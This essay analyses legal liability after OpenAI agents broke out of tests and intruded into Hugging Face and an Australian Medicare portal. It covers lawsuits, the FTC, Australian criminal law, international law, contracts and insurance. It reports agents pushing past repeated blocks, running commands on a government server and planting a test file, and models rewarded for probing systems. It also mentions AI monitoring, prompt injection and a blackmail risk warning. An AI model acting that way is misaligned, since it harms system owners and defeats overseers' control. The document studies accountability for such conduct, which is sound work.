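
Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public-interest law nonprofit, sued OpenAI seven weeks before the state did. It argues that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law" by failing to control hundreds of agents that it knew were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Anthropic, however, has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

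The law in question is section 502 of the California Penal Code, which punishes, among other things, anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone or something else to access it. Knowledge is easier to prove than the intent that the main federal hacking offence requires, and "causes" fits a company whose software broke in. OpenAI can still argue that it did not know its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems until they had been shut out. The nonprofit would have to persuade a judge that knowing about earlier escapes is enough, and judges tend to be cautious about widening a criminal statute.

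The nonprofit also has to show that it has standing, meaning that it is entitled to sue. Section 502 lets the owner or lessee of the affected system or data sue for damage or loss, which would allow a claim by Hugging Face but not by a campaign group. The nonprofit has therefore sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant rely on a breach of another statute. But since California's voters changed that law in 2004, a private claimant must have lost money or property because of the unlawful practice.

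The nonprofit's best hope is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). An insurer had threatened doctors who referred patients outside its network, and the doctors' association spent staff time helping its members respond. California's supreme court held that diverting staff could count as a loss of money or property if the association was pursuing its existing mission and the work was separate from the lawsuit. The second condition is harder to meet for an organisation whose main activity is law. Staff time spent advising researchers about rogue agents might qualify, but not time spent preparing to sue OpenAI.

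### Requests to stop new models

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the July attack, over ChatGPT's effects on users, especially children. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case is under way. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the injunction would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. It would also stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

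In its request, Florida cites the Hugging Face attack and says that OpenAI and other developers have asked governments to "tie them to the mast", a reference to their calls for regulation. But a temporary injunction is meant to protect the claimant until the court decides the lawsuit's claims, and harm to teenagers from a chatbot has little to do with agents escaping from a test. A judge might reasonably restrict ChatGPT in Florida but refuse to halt research in California.

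Three days before Florida's filing, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards. The pause makes an emergency order look less urgent, but OpenAI alone decides when to end it. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT's users. They also want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

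The four nonprofits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, make the most far-reaching demands. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that they want to bar five companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their most capable current model. They also want to prohibit work on systems that improve themselves without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*.

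The groups rely heavily on the companies' own statements. They cite a 10 November filing in which Anthropic warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements make it harder for a company to deny the danger, but they do not prove that its next model will cause harm. A judge would normally want evidence that harm is likely before ordering a freeze. On standing, National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development* reports that the groups say they diverted resources from other planned work. That fits the *Aetna* test better than litigation costs would, although the groups will need to show what they spent and why.

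A freeze is also a poor match for the July attack. The agents ran on models that already existed, so if "current" includes unreleased models, OpenAI could have obeyed the order and still run the same tests. The judge would also have to decide whether a model that is better at mathematics but worse at hacking counts as "more capable."

Before any AI agent broke into Hugging Face, people had already asked courts to stop AI development. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* describes a proposed 2023 class action whose plaintiffs wanted a temporary freeze and an independent council to approve uses of OpenAI's products. Neither that case nor a later one in Hawaii stopped OpenAI from developing new models.

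### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's inquiry into possible harm to consumers became public on 30 September. Axios reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the July attack. The FTC has not announced any charges, but its powers to act against deceptive and unfair practices could apply. Deceptive practices mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Unfair practices cause, or are likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

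Hugging Face's users had not chosen OpenAI, so they could not have avoided the July attack by choosing a more careful AI company. The FTC also has a helpful precedent from 2015, when a federal appeals court let it pursue the hotel chain Wyndham over weak security after hackers had stolen customers' card details. Wyndham was itself a victim of the hackers, whereas OpenAI was running the agents that did the hacking. OpenAI's best reply would be that most of the known harm fell on businesses, and that the value of safety testing outweighs the harm to consumers.

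The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to recover money for consumers. The agency usually relies on a settlement that lasts 20 years and requires regular outside assessments. A company that violates one can face a large penalty. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order.

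### Can a judge design safety controls?

If California wins, a single judge will probably write the rules for OpenAI's tests, because the state's supreme court held in 2020 that there is no right to a jury in unfair-competition cases. Reuters reports that Bonta wants OpenAI to test and develop its models "safely", but an order worded that way might be overturned on appeal. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court cancelled an order requiring a medical laboratory to have a reasonable security programme, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. That ruling does not bind California's courts, but they also require injunctions to be clear.

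A detailed order would have the opposite problem, because engineers disagree about what works. According to Johnson, METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A judge who ordered "adequate monitoring" would have to decide whether either is enough, and might have to decide again for the next model. Florida's plan would give these decisions to an outside body, but someone would still have to choose that body and tell it what to approve.

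In the Hawaii case, a resident asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could demonstrate adequate safety measures. According to his account in Today Headline, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, OpenAI argued that courts should stay out of AI regulation altogether because it is a "political question" for Congress and the president. That is a good objection to freezing an industry, which would affect national security, medical research and many people who are not in court, but a poor one to an order against further break-ins, because courts have long ordered trespassers to stay off other people's property.

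A judge could also leave the engineering to OpenAI and regulate its decisions. An order could require the company to stop a test run whenever agents gain unauthorized access, to have a named executive approve any restart, and to notify the owner of an affected system within three days. A court-appointed expert could check compliance from logs and dated records. Under such an order, OpenAI would have had to stop the run on 27 June. But the order would bind only OpenAI, so Anthropic, Google and Meta could keep testing their models under their own rules.

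## When the system broken into belongs to a foreign government

A court order in California does little for a victim overseas, but a foreign government has its own police, prosecutors and parliament, and it can make a diplomatic complaint to the United States. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal. Australian police said in November that they had not opened an investigation, although Australian law on corporate crime is in some ways tougher than American law.

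### Ninety-eight days from break-in to announcement

The agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal task at OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. On 18 June in the United States, early morning on 19 June in eastern Australia, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an ageing portal where researchers look up aggregate figures on the country's public health insurance.

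According to OpenAI's later notice, the agent found a way to run instructions on the server through the public page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* lists credentials among what the model retrieved, but both OpenAI's notice and a briefing for Australian ministers contradict this.

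What the agents did on other sites is less clear. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that in September the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said contacts with the health institute, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department appeared "entirely normal". By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites. The premier of New South Wales also said an agent had got into a research database at the crime statistics bureau, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026).

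| What was happening | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not noticed the intrusion | 18 June to 11 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 11 August to 10 September | 30 |
| Services Australia had the notice, but the Prime Minister's office did not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| The Prime Minister's office knew, but the public did not | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

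OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing billions of past training and test runs. It then emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a mailbox for members of the public to report security flaws. Staff check that mailbox once a day and did not see the message until the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline. Australian officials were slow too, but the 30 days before the email are much harder to excuse. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles met OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, about a week before the notice arrived.

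Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach from New York on 24 September, Australian time. He said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". He also promised to examine why the government's own systems had missed the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### Testimony, and a review the government has not published

In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney that OpenAI had delayed notification to understand the facts, and had since learned to tell victims even when it had only partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents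 involving its agents, which suggests that the few dozen messages California has received cover only some of those incidents.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during testing, which had allowed it to warn New South Wales of another case of improper access within 48 hours. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had checked hundreds of millions of conversation logs and found no similar case on Australian sites. Both companies acknowledged that notification was currently at their discretion, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*.

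Meanwhile the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* included whether current offences, liabilities and penalties were sufficient. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including that it consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. It also promised a regulator with power to impose large penalties. But it withheld the review's findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The public record therefore consists of testimony, correspondence and recommendations, and does not settle whether OpenAI committed an offence.

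### Australia's computer offences

Part 10.7 of the Criminal Code, Australia's main federal criminal statute, contains the computer offences. Section 478.1 makes it a crime to intentionally cause access to restricted data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A person "causes" access by contributing to it substantially, which could cover the OpenAI staff who launched the agent. Data is "restricted" if an access control system protects it. OpenAI might argue that the data had no such protection because the server ran commands from a public page, but Albanese said that the agent had met repeated blocks.

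Section 477.2 carries up to ten years in prison. It covers a person who causes a change to data knowing that it is unauthorised, and who is reckless about whether the change will impair access to the data or the data's reliability, security or operation. The change need not do any damage. Adding data counts as a change, so even the agent's small test file could qualify.

The Australian offences apply to conduct that takes place entirely abroad if a result of it occurs in Australia, and entry into an Australian government server should count as such a result. A foreign company has a defence if its own country has no corresponding offence, but the United States has one in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Attorney-General, a government minister, must consent before prosecutors can charge a foreign company over conduct wholly outside Australia.

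The main difficulty is again the mental element. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the access or to have known about it at the time, and section 477.2 also requires knowledge. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) records calls for a prosecution, while Head Topics asserts that the agent broke no current law. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the Australian Federal Police said there was no case because they had not received a formal report of a crime, which would most obviously have come from the government itself.

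A conviction would also cost OpenAI very little. Under the usual formula for converting prison terms into corporate fines, the maximum in June 2026 was about A$198,000 for an offence under section 478.1 and A$990,000 under section 477.2. OpenAI said in October it was spending more than US$500,000 (A$717,000) a day on reviewing past incidents, so the smaller fine would equal less than seven hours of that spending. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because "it's almost impossible to fine them enough".

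### When a company's culture can supply the intent

Prosecutors may be able to overcome the missing intent by using Part 2.5 of the Criminal Code, which treats a company as having intention, knowledge or recklessness if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. They can prove this through the conduct of directors or senior managers. They can also prove it by showing that the company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offending, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. Culture includes attitudes, policies and practices, which need only have existed in the part of the company where the events took place.

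American courts need an employee whose intent they can attribute to the company, but under Part 2.5 the prosecutor can rely on how the company was run. A company could be guilty if its research team routinely let agents break into outside systems, even if the directors knew nothing and no engineer wanted any particular break-in. The rule about failing to maintain a lawful culture goes furthest, because it lets a prosecutor prove something close to negligence instead of intention.

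However, a company can only have "permitted" an offence if there was one, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about what an offence requires here. On a broad reading, the company's culture can satisfy the requirement of intention, so no individual needs to have had it. On a stricter reading, an employee must have committed the whole offence, including its mental element, before the company can be liable. Part 2.5 would then not cover an autonomous intrusion, because an AI agent is not a person who can commit an offence.

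The wording partly supports the stricter reading, because courts must consider, among other factors, what "the employee, agent or officer" who committed the offence expected senior managers to allow. The rule's purpose supports the broad reading, because its drafters wanted to reach companies where the fault lay with the organisation rather than with any one person. Prosecutors have rarely relied on the culture rules, so there is little case law to settle which reading is correct.

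Even on the broad reading, a prosecutor would need evidence of what OpenAI tolerated before 18 June. The obvious starting point is the May escapes, part of which an internal team saw at the time. The rewards that models received in training for probing nearby systems are evidence of tolerance only if staff knew about the practice and let it continue. The 27 June decision not to stop a test run came nine days after the Medicare intrusion, so it is at best indirect evidence of earlier attitudes.

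The most useful documents would be staff messages about the May escapes, any rules on contact with outside systems, and records of whether anyone stopped a run or changed a reward after a breach. OpenAI could reply that letting agents explore its own network is very different from letting them enter a government's. A jury would have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that the company tolerated agents entering a government's network.

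The proposed "failure to prevent" offence would avoid much of this argument. As Information Age describes it, a developer would be guilty if its model did harm and the company had not taken "reasonable steps" to stop it. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if an associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The bribery offence requires a crime by the associate, whereas the proposal refers only to "harmful conduct", which software can cause. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said there should never be an argument that someone "didn't know the computer was loaded". But the government has agreed only to consider the offence, and has not said who would have to prove that the steps were reasonable.

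### Is the United States responsible?

Australia could instead try to hold the country where OpenAI is based responsible. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed articles on state responsibility that courts often treat as a statement of existing law. Under them, a state is responsible for an act only if the act counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations. A private company's conduct does not normally count as the state's, but the articles include exceptions.

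| Article | When private conduct counts as the state's | The Medicare intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The law gives a company governmental powers, such as guarding prisoners, and it is using them | OpenAI was testing its own model, which is not a governmental power |
| 8 | The company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | No evidence has emerged that any American official directed the task |
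| 11 | The state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own | Nothing suggests that Washington has done so |

The control that Article 8 requires is difficult to prove. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had funded, trained and armed the Contra rebels. It did not attribute their abuses to the United States, because it lacked proof of American control over the operations in which they committed them. Regulating OpenAI or buying its products would therefore not be enough either. Adoption under Article 11 also requires more than sympathy. Iran became responsible for the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 after its leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it. An American official who merely defended OpenAI against criticism would not be adopting its conduct.

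If a government gave a developer official powers to carry out cyber operations, and the developer's agent exceeded its instructions while using those powers, the government would probably still be responsible under Article 7.

Even if the June intrusion counted as an American act, Australia would have to identify an obligation that the intrusion breached. States disagree about whether entering another country's server without damaging it violates sovereignty. The United Kingdom, for instance, does not accept a separate rule against such entry. International law also does not generally prohibit spying. Australia's case would be weak, because the agent copied health statistics and left a test file.

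### The disputed duty to stop harm from one's territory

A state can also be at fault for what it lets others do. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, without establishing who had laid the mines, because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court ruled that states must not knowingly let others use their territory to violate another state's rights.

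The arbitrators in *Trail Smelter* (1941) had applied a similar idea to a private company. Fumes from a Canadian smelter were damaging farmland in Washington State, and the arbitrators held Canada responsible and set controls on how the smelter operated. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and the arbitrators limited the principle to serious harm proved by clear evidence.

*Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by legal experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre, extends this duty to computer networks. A state that knows of an operation from its territory must take feasible steps to stop it if the operation affects another state's rights with serious consequences. The experts rejected a general duty to monitor networks or prevent attacks. France, Germany and the Netherlands accept that due diligence is binding in cyberspace, while the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Israel have expressed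 doubts. Australia has taken the cautious public position that a state should take reasonable steps to end an internationally wrongful act from its territory if it is aware of the act and able to end it.

On that standard, Australia has a weak claim. There is no sign that American officials knew of the intrusion in June, when OpenAI had not noticed it either, and the harm was slight. A future claim could be stronger. If the US government learned that a test run was attacking hospitals abroad and left it running, its position would be fairly close to Albania's. Knowing only that such tests sometimes go wrong would probably not be enough, because the Albanian government must have known about a particular minefield.

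### Getting evidence and defendants from abroad

Australian investigators would need records that OpenAI holds in the United States. In September Australia's cyber intelligence agency relied on the company's cooperation and had to arrange a call with its security team in San Francisco. If OpenAI refused, Australia could send a request to the US Justice Department under a treaty on assistance in criminal cases, but that can take many months. A newer agreement lets Australian authorities send orders directly to American technology companies, but only if the orders don't target Americans and the offence has a maximum sentence of at least three years. An investigation into OpenAI's own staff under section 478.1 would meet neither condition.

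Australia cannot extradite a company, so it would have to find an individual to charge. The extradition treaty covers crimes that carry more than a year in prison in both countries. Section 478.1 meets that condition, but the basic American offence of unauthorised access carries at most a year without an aggravating factor, such as financial gain. Extradition might therefore fail even if someone had intended the break-in. If an Australian court convicted OpenAI itself, American courts would not collect the fine.

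Australia could also sue in California, since the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows claims by government bodies. It would gain access to OpenAI's documents through the court, but like any other victim, it would have to prove intent.

Control over access to the Australian market gives the government more practical power, because it could require companies to accept independent testing before they do business there. But the government also hopes to persuade AI companies to train models in Australia, which it believes would give its authorities "access and influence". Pressing OpenAI harder would increase the risk of losing that investment, and the government may also come to depend on the same companies as suppliers.

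## Dividing the cost between developer, deployer, user and insurer

When a developer loses control of agents in its own tests, the victim has one obvious company to sue. A commercial agent involves more parties. Suppose a travel firm builds a price-collecting agent on a developer's model, one of its employees writes the instruction, and the agent breaks into a booking company's system and causes $10 million in losses. Suppose also that a court finds both the developer and the travel firm negligent and allows recovery of the full sum, although courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss. The employee may be liable too, but the travel firm is liable for her carelessness at work, so the main dispute is between the two companies.

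### One loss of $10 million

A jury might put 60% of the fault on the developer, because its model tends to break through blocks, and 30% on the travel firm, because it gave the agent unrestricted internet access. The other 10% might fall on the booking company for ignoring a known flaw in its system. In most states, that 10% share would reduce the booking company's compensation to $9 million.

Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own share, here $6 million and $3 million. Under *joint and several liability*, the booking company can collect all $9 million from either defendant. A defendant that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the other through a claim for *contribution*. An *indemnity* is a promise to bear someone else's liability, and it can move the whole cost from one company to another.

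| Rule and circumstances | Victim receives | Developer pays in the end | Travel firm pays in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, both companies can pay | $9 million | $6 million | $3 million |
| Several liability, travel firm has only $1 million | $7 million | $6 million | $1 million |
| Joint and several liability, travel firm has only $1 million | $9 million | $8 million | $1 million |
| Joint and several liability, travel firm can pay and has indemnified the developer | $9 million | Nothing | $9 million |

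The rule varies by state. California keeps joint and several liability for financial losses, Florida has abolished it for most negligence claims, and Texas generally applies it only to a defendant that is more than 50% at fault. In Texas the developer could have to pay the full $9 million, while the travel firm would owe the victim at most $3 million. A difference of a few percentage points in fault can change what a defendant owes by millions of dollars, but courts have no established method for dividing fault between a model's training and a customer's settings.

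### The developers' standard terms

Companies can agree in advance to divide the cost differently. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for the actions of "dots", its name for a kind of autonomous agent, and for supervising them in a way that suits the task. ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of companies' terms, dates this clause to 30 September.

Under its May 2025 services agreement for businesses, OpenAI indemnifies customers (covers their liability to outsiders) only against claims that its services infringe intellectual property, such as a copyright, and not against claims over a break-in. Customers must indemnify OpenAI against claims related to their applications or content, or to any use that breaches the agreement. The agreement caps each side's liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for indemnities, gross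 negligence and wilful misconduct.

If the travel firm had signed such an agreement and paid $200,000 a year, it could owe the developer the whole $9 million under its uncapped indemnity. But it could recover at most $200,000 from the developer unless it proved gross negligence or worse. Its lawyers might argue that a cap on liability "under the Agreement" doesn't apply to contribution, because contribution is a duty under general law.

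Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) left less room for that argument, because their liability cap expressly covered negligence claims. They also required customers to indemnify Anthropic against claims related to their prompts, with an exception for Anthropic's own violations of law. Almost every break-in by an agent follows from some prompt, however innocent. Anthropic has since replaced these terms with a June 2025 edition, which ConductAtlas found still in use in October 2026, so the details may differ. For trial versions of its products, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is lower, which is very little for a business trying out a new agent feature before its full release.

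A deployer may also have to pay for its customers' behaviour. Anthropic's usage policy, revised from 12 November, governs how anyone uses its model Claude. In *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), the law firm Marks & Clerk warns that a company with a Claude-based chatbot may face consequences for what its users do. An archived edition of Anthropic's consumer terms also makes consumers responsible for all actions that Claude takes on their instructions. Google has promised since 2023 to defend cloud customers over generative AI, but that promise too concerns intellectual property.

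According to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, Meta has placed responsibility for AI errors entirely on business customers since 30 October, and a business that disagrees must stop using Meta's products commercially. Public pressure can sometimes soften such terms. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that OpenAI narrowed a broad release of legal claims within hours of the outlet's first enquiry on 18 November. Businesses still give up certain claims arising from their own "Business Agent", essentially a company-specific chatbot.

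Courts will not enforce every clause that shifts liability to customers. California law voids contracts that exempt a company from responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. California courts are also reluctant to make a customer pay for a supplier's active negligence unless the indemnity clearly covers it. A developer that ignored repeated warnings about its model might therefore be unable to pass the cost on to its customers.

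### Why the victim can ignore the contract

A contract binds only the parties that agreed to it. The booking company never accepted a liability cap, so it can sue the developer for the full $9 million. The developer may then demand the money from the travel firm, but the booking company does not have to wait for the outcome of that separate dispute.

Things are less clear if the victim is also a customer of the developer. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires disputes with customers to go to arbitration, including disputes that arose before the agreement. A developer could try to use such a clause against a victim that had bought its services for an unrelated purpose. A judge might well decide that the intrusion has nothing to do with the subscription, but arguing the point could still delay the case.

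Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market listing that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over autonomous agents, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* adds that Anthropic expects customers might sue even where they configured, deployed or supervised the agent themselves. These warnings do not mean that Anthropic expects to lose such cases, because companies commonly list many risks before going public, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

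Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has rejected the idea that agents simply "break loose", according to Free Press Journal, and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. But he also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result nobody foresaw.

### Agents in bank accounts

Banks already face the question of who should pay for an agent's actions. FedScoop reports that some American institutions say a customer who lets an outside agent into an account should be liable for what it does there. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, wants to keep agents out of accounts for now. It worries about prompt injection, in which a fraudster hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, declined to tell senators who should pay for a rogue agent's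 unauthorised transfer.

Under federal payment rules, a consumer who promptly reports an unauthorised transfer generally loses no more than $50. But a transfer normally counts as authorised if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it, and it is uncertain whether a court would apply this exception to a customer who gave an AI agent a password. A bank can argue that the exception applies. The customer can reply that software is not a person, and the bank can answer that the company operating the agent counts as a person.

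The banks' position is understandable but a little too convenient for them. Customers can limit what they share, but only a bank can offer an agent a login that lets it see balances but not move money.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions, which keeps the combined cost of accidents and their prevention as low as possible.

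The developer can usually prevent harm from a defect in the model at the lowest cost. If retraining costs $2 million and protects 10,000 business customers, it would be cheaper for customers to protect themselves only if each could do so for less than $200 on average. Many customers also would not know what to guard against.

Excessive permissions are different because the deployer can prevent them more easily than the developer can. The travel firm could have spent an afternoon restricting its agent to a list of hotel websites, whereas the developer did not know which sites the firm needed. If the developer paid for every such mistake, careful customers would subsidise careless ones through higher prices.

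A user can easily avoid typing a reckless instruction, such as "get those prices whatever it takes", which suggests that the user should pay for the resulting intrusion. But people will predictably type such things, and a developer may be able to train a model to treat them as enthusiasm rather than permission to hack. The more common these instructions are, the stronger the case for making the developer pay at least part of the cost.

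An incident can have more than one of these causes. The agent that wiped PocketOS's data probably had excessive permissions, but a better model might have stopped to ask. Dividing liability by fault gives each company some incentive to prevent such incidents, whereas a standard contract that makes the customer bear the whole cost removes much of the developer's incentive to fix its model.

Large companies can perhaps negotiate the terms of these contracts or buy elsewhere, but a small firm typically has to accept them as written and has few model developers to choose from. Legislatures have intervened in a comparable situation. California, for example, voids clauses in construction contracts that make one party pay for harm caused solely by the other's negligence. A similar rule for AI would let developers shift the cost of a customer's bad settings, but not the cost of their own defective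 models.

### Defendants who cannot pay

All of this assumes that the responsible company can pay. Suppose a firm worth $5 million has an agent with a 1% chance of causing $100 million in harm. The expected harm is $1 million, but the firm can lose only what it has, so it expects to pay 1% of $5 million, or $50,000. It would reject a $100,000 precaution that removed the danger completely, even though the precaution costs a tenth of the expected harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and stricter liability rules do not solve it because a bankrupt firm pays the same under any of them.

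The largest developers can more easily pay for ordinary intrusions. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. A $100 million intrusion would use less than a thousandth of that. Anthropic could not pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe, and it also owes around $450 billion under cloud computing contracts over the next seven to ten years. For ordinary intrusions, small agent builders and deployers are the defendants most likely to run out of money. A big company could deliberately create the same risk by putting its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets.

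### Compulsory insurance, and what insurers exclude

A government could require companies to insure against the harm their agents do before letting them operate. An insurer that covered the small firm for the full $100 million would charge at least $1 million. If the $100,000 precaution removed the risk, the premium would fall by far more than the precaution cost, so the firm would pay for the precaution.

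This works only if the insurer can check that the precaution exists and the law requires enough cover. With only $10 million of cover, the firm and its insurer together could pay at most $15 million, so their combined expected cost would be just $150,000.

Insurers pool risks that are unlikely to occur together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, total claims will be around $100 million in a normal year and will almost never exceed $200 million. But if all 1,000 firms use the same model and one flaw affects them all, the insurer faces a 1% yearly chance of $10 billion in claims. Experts at the panel Keith covered raised this problem of shared vulnerabilities and also said the technology changes too quickly for insurers to price the risk easily.

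Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. Insurers have so far made only limited use of them. General liability policies already offered little cover for intrusions, because the standard form has long stated that electronic data is not tangible property. Cyber and professional liability policies are more relevant, but their older exclusions, such as those for security incidents, may also defeat a claim about an agent.

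Specialised AI insurance also has gaps. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude systems the customer cannot explain. The exclusion for unexplainable systems could apply to nearly every agent built on a large language model.

National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* draws a parallel with cyber insurance, which grew into a separate market after insurers started excluding hacking from ordinary policies. This precedent is encouraging for losses of $10 million, but Anthropic doubts that the whole insurance industry has the capacity to cover catastrophic losses.

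Even the largest companies have bought fairly little cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, which would set money aside for claims but leave the risk with OpenAI.

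Compulsory insurance would amount to a ban if no insurer sold it. Insurers can refuse a risk because they lack data as well as because it is dangerous, so their refusal does not by itself show that an activity should be banned, although some people think it does. A sensible law would start by requiring modest cover for ordinary intrusions and raise the amount as claims data accumulates.

### A pool like the one for nuclear accidents

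Keith reports that the panel also discussed the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because private insurers would not fully cover nuclear power stations. The operator of each large reactor must now buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors pay into a shared fund, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The Act caps the industry's liability at the total of these two layers, about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about anything beyond that.

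Five frontier developers could copy this by each buying $500 million of insurance and pledging $2 billion towards an accident at any of the five. Victims of an accident could then draw on $10.5 billion, made up of the responsible developer's insurance and all five pledges. Because the pool would collect most of the money only after an accident, no insurer would have to predict the risk precisely. Each developer would also have a reason to care about its competitors' safety. Nuclear operators set up a joint body to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

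The liability cap is the most questionable part to copy. It subsidizes the industry because others bear any harm above the cap, and that is the harm that most worries people about AI. A reactor is also a licensed plant in a known place, whereas agents run in thousands of businesses. A pool would therefore suit frontier developers, especially for their internal use of models, far better than it would suit everyone who deploys an agent. The pool could work without a cap, although developers would probably demand one in return for joining.

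### Punitive damages for near misses

Insurance and pools pay for harm that has happened. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes also charging developers for harm they narrowly avoided. He argues that courts cannot collect the damages from a catastrophe if they exceed what the responsible company can pay, so courts should collect them earlier, in smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

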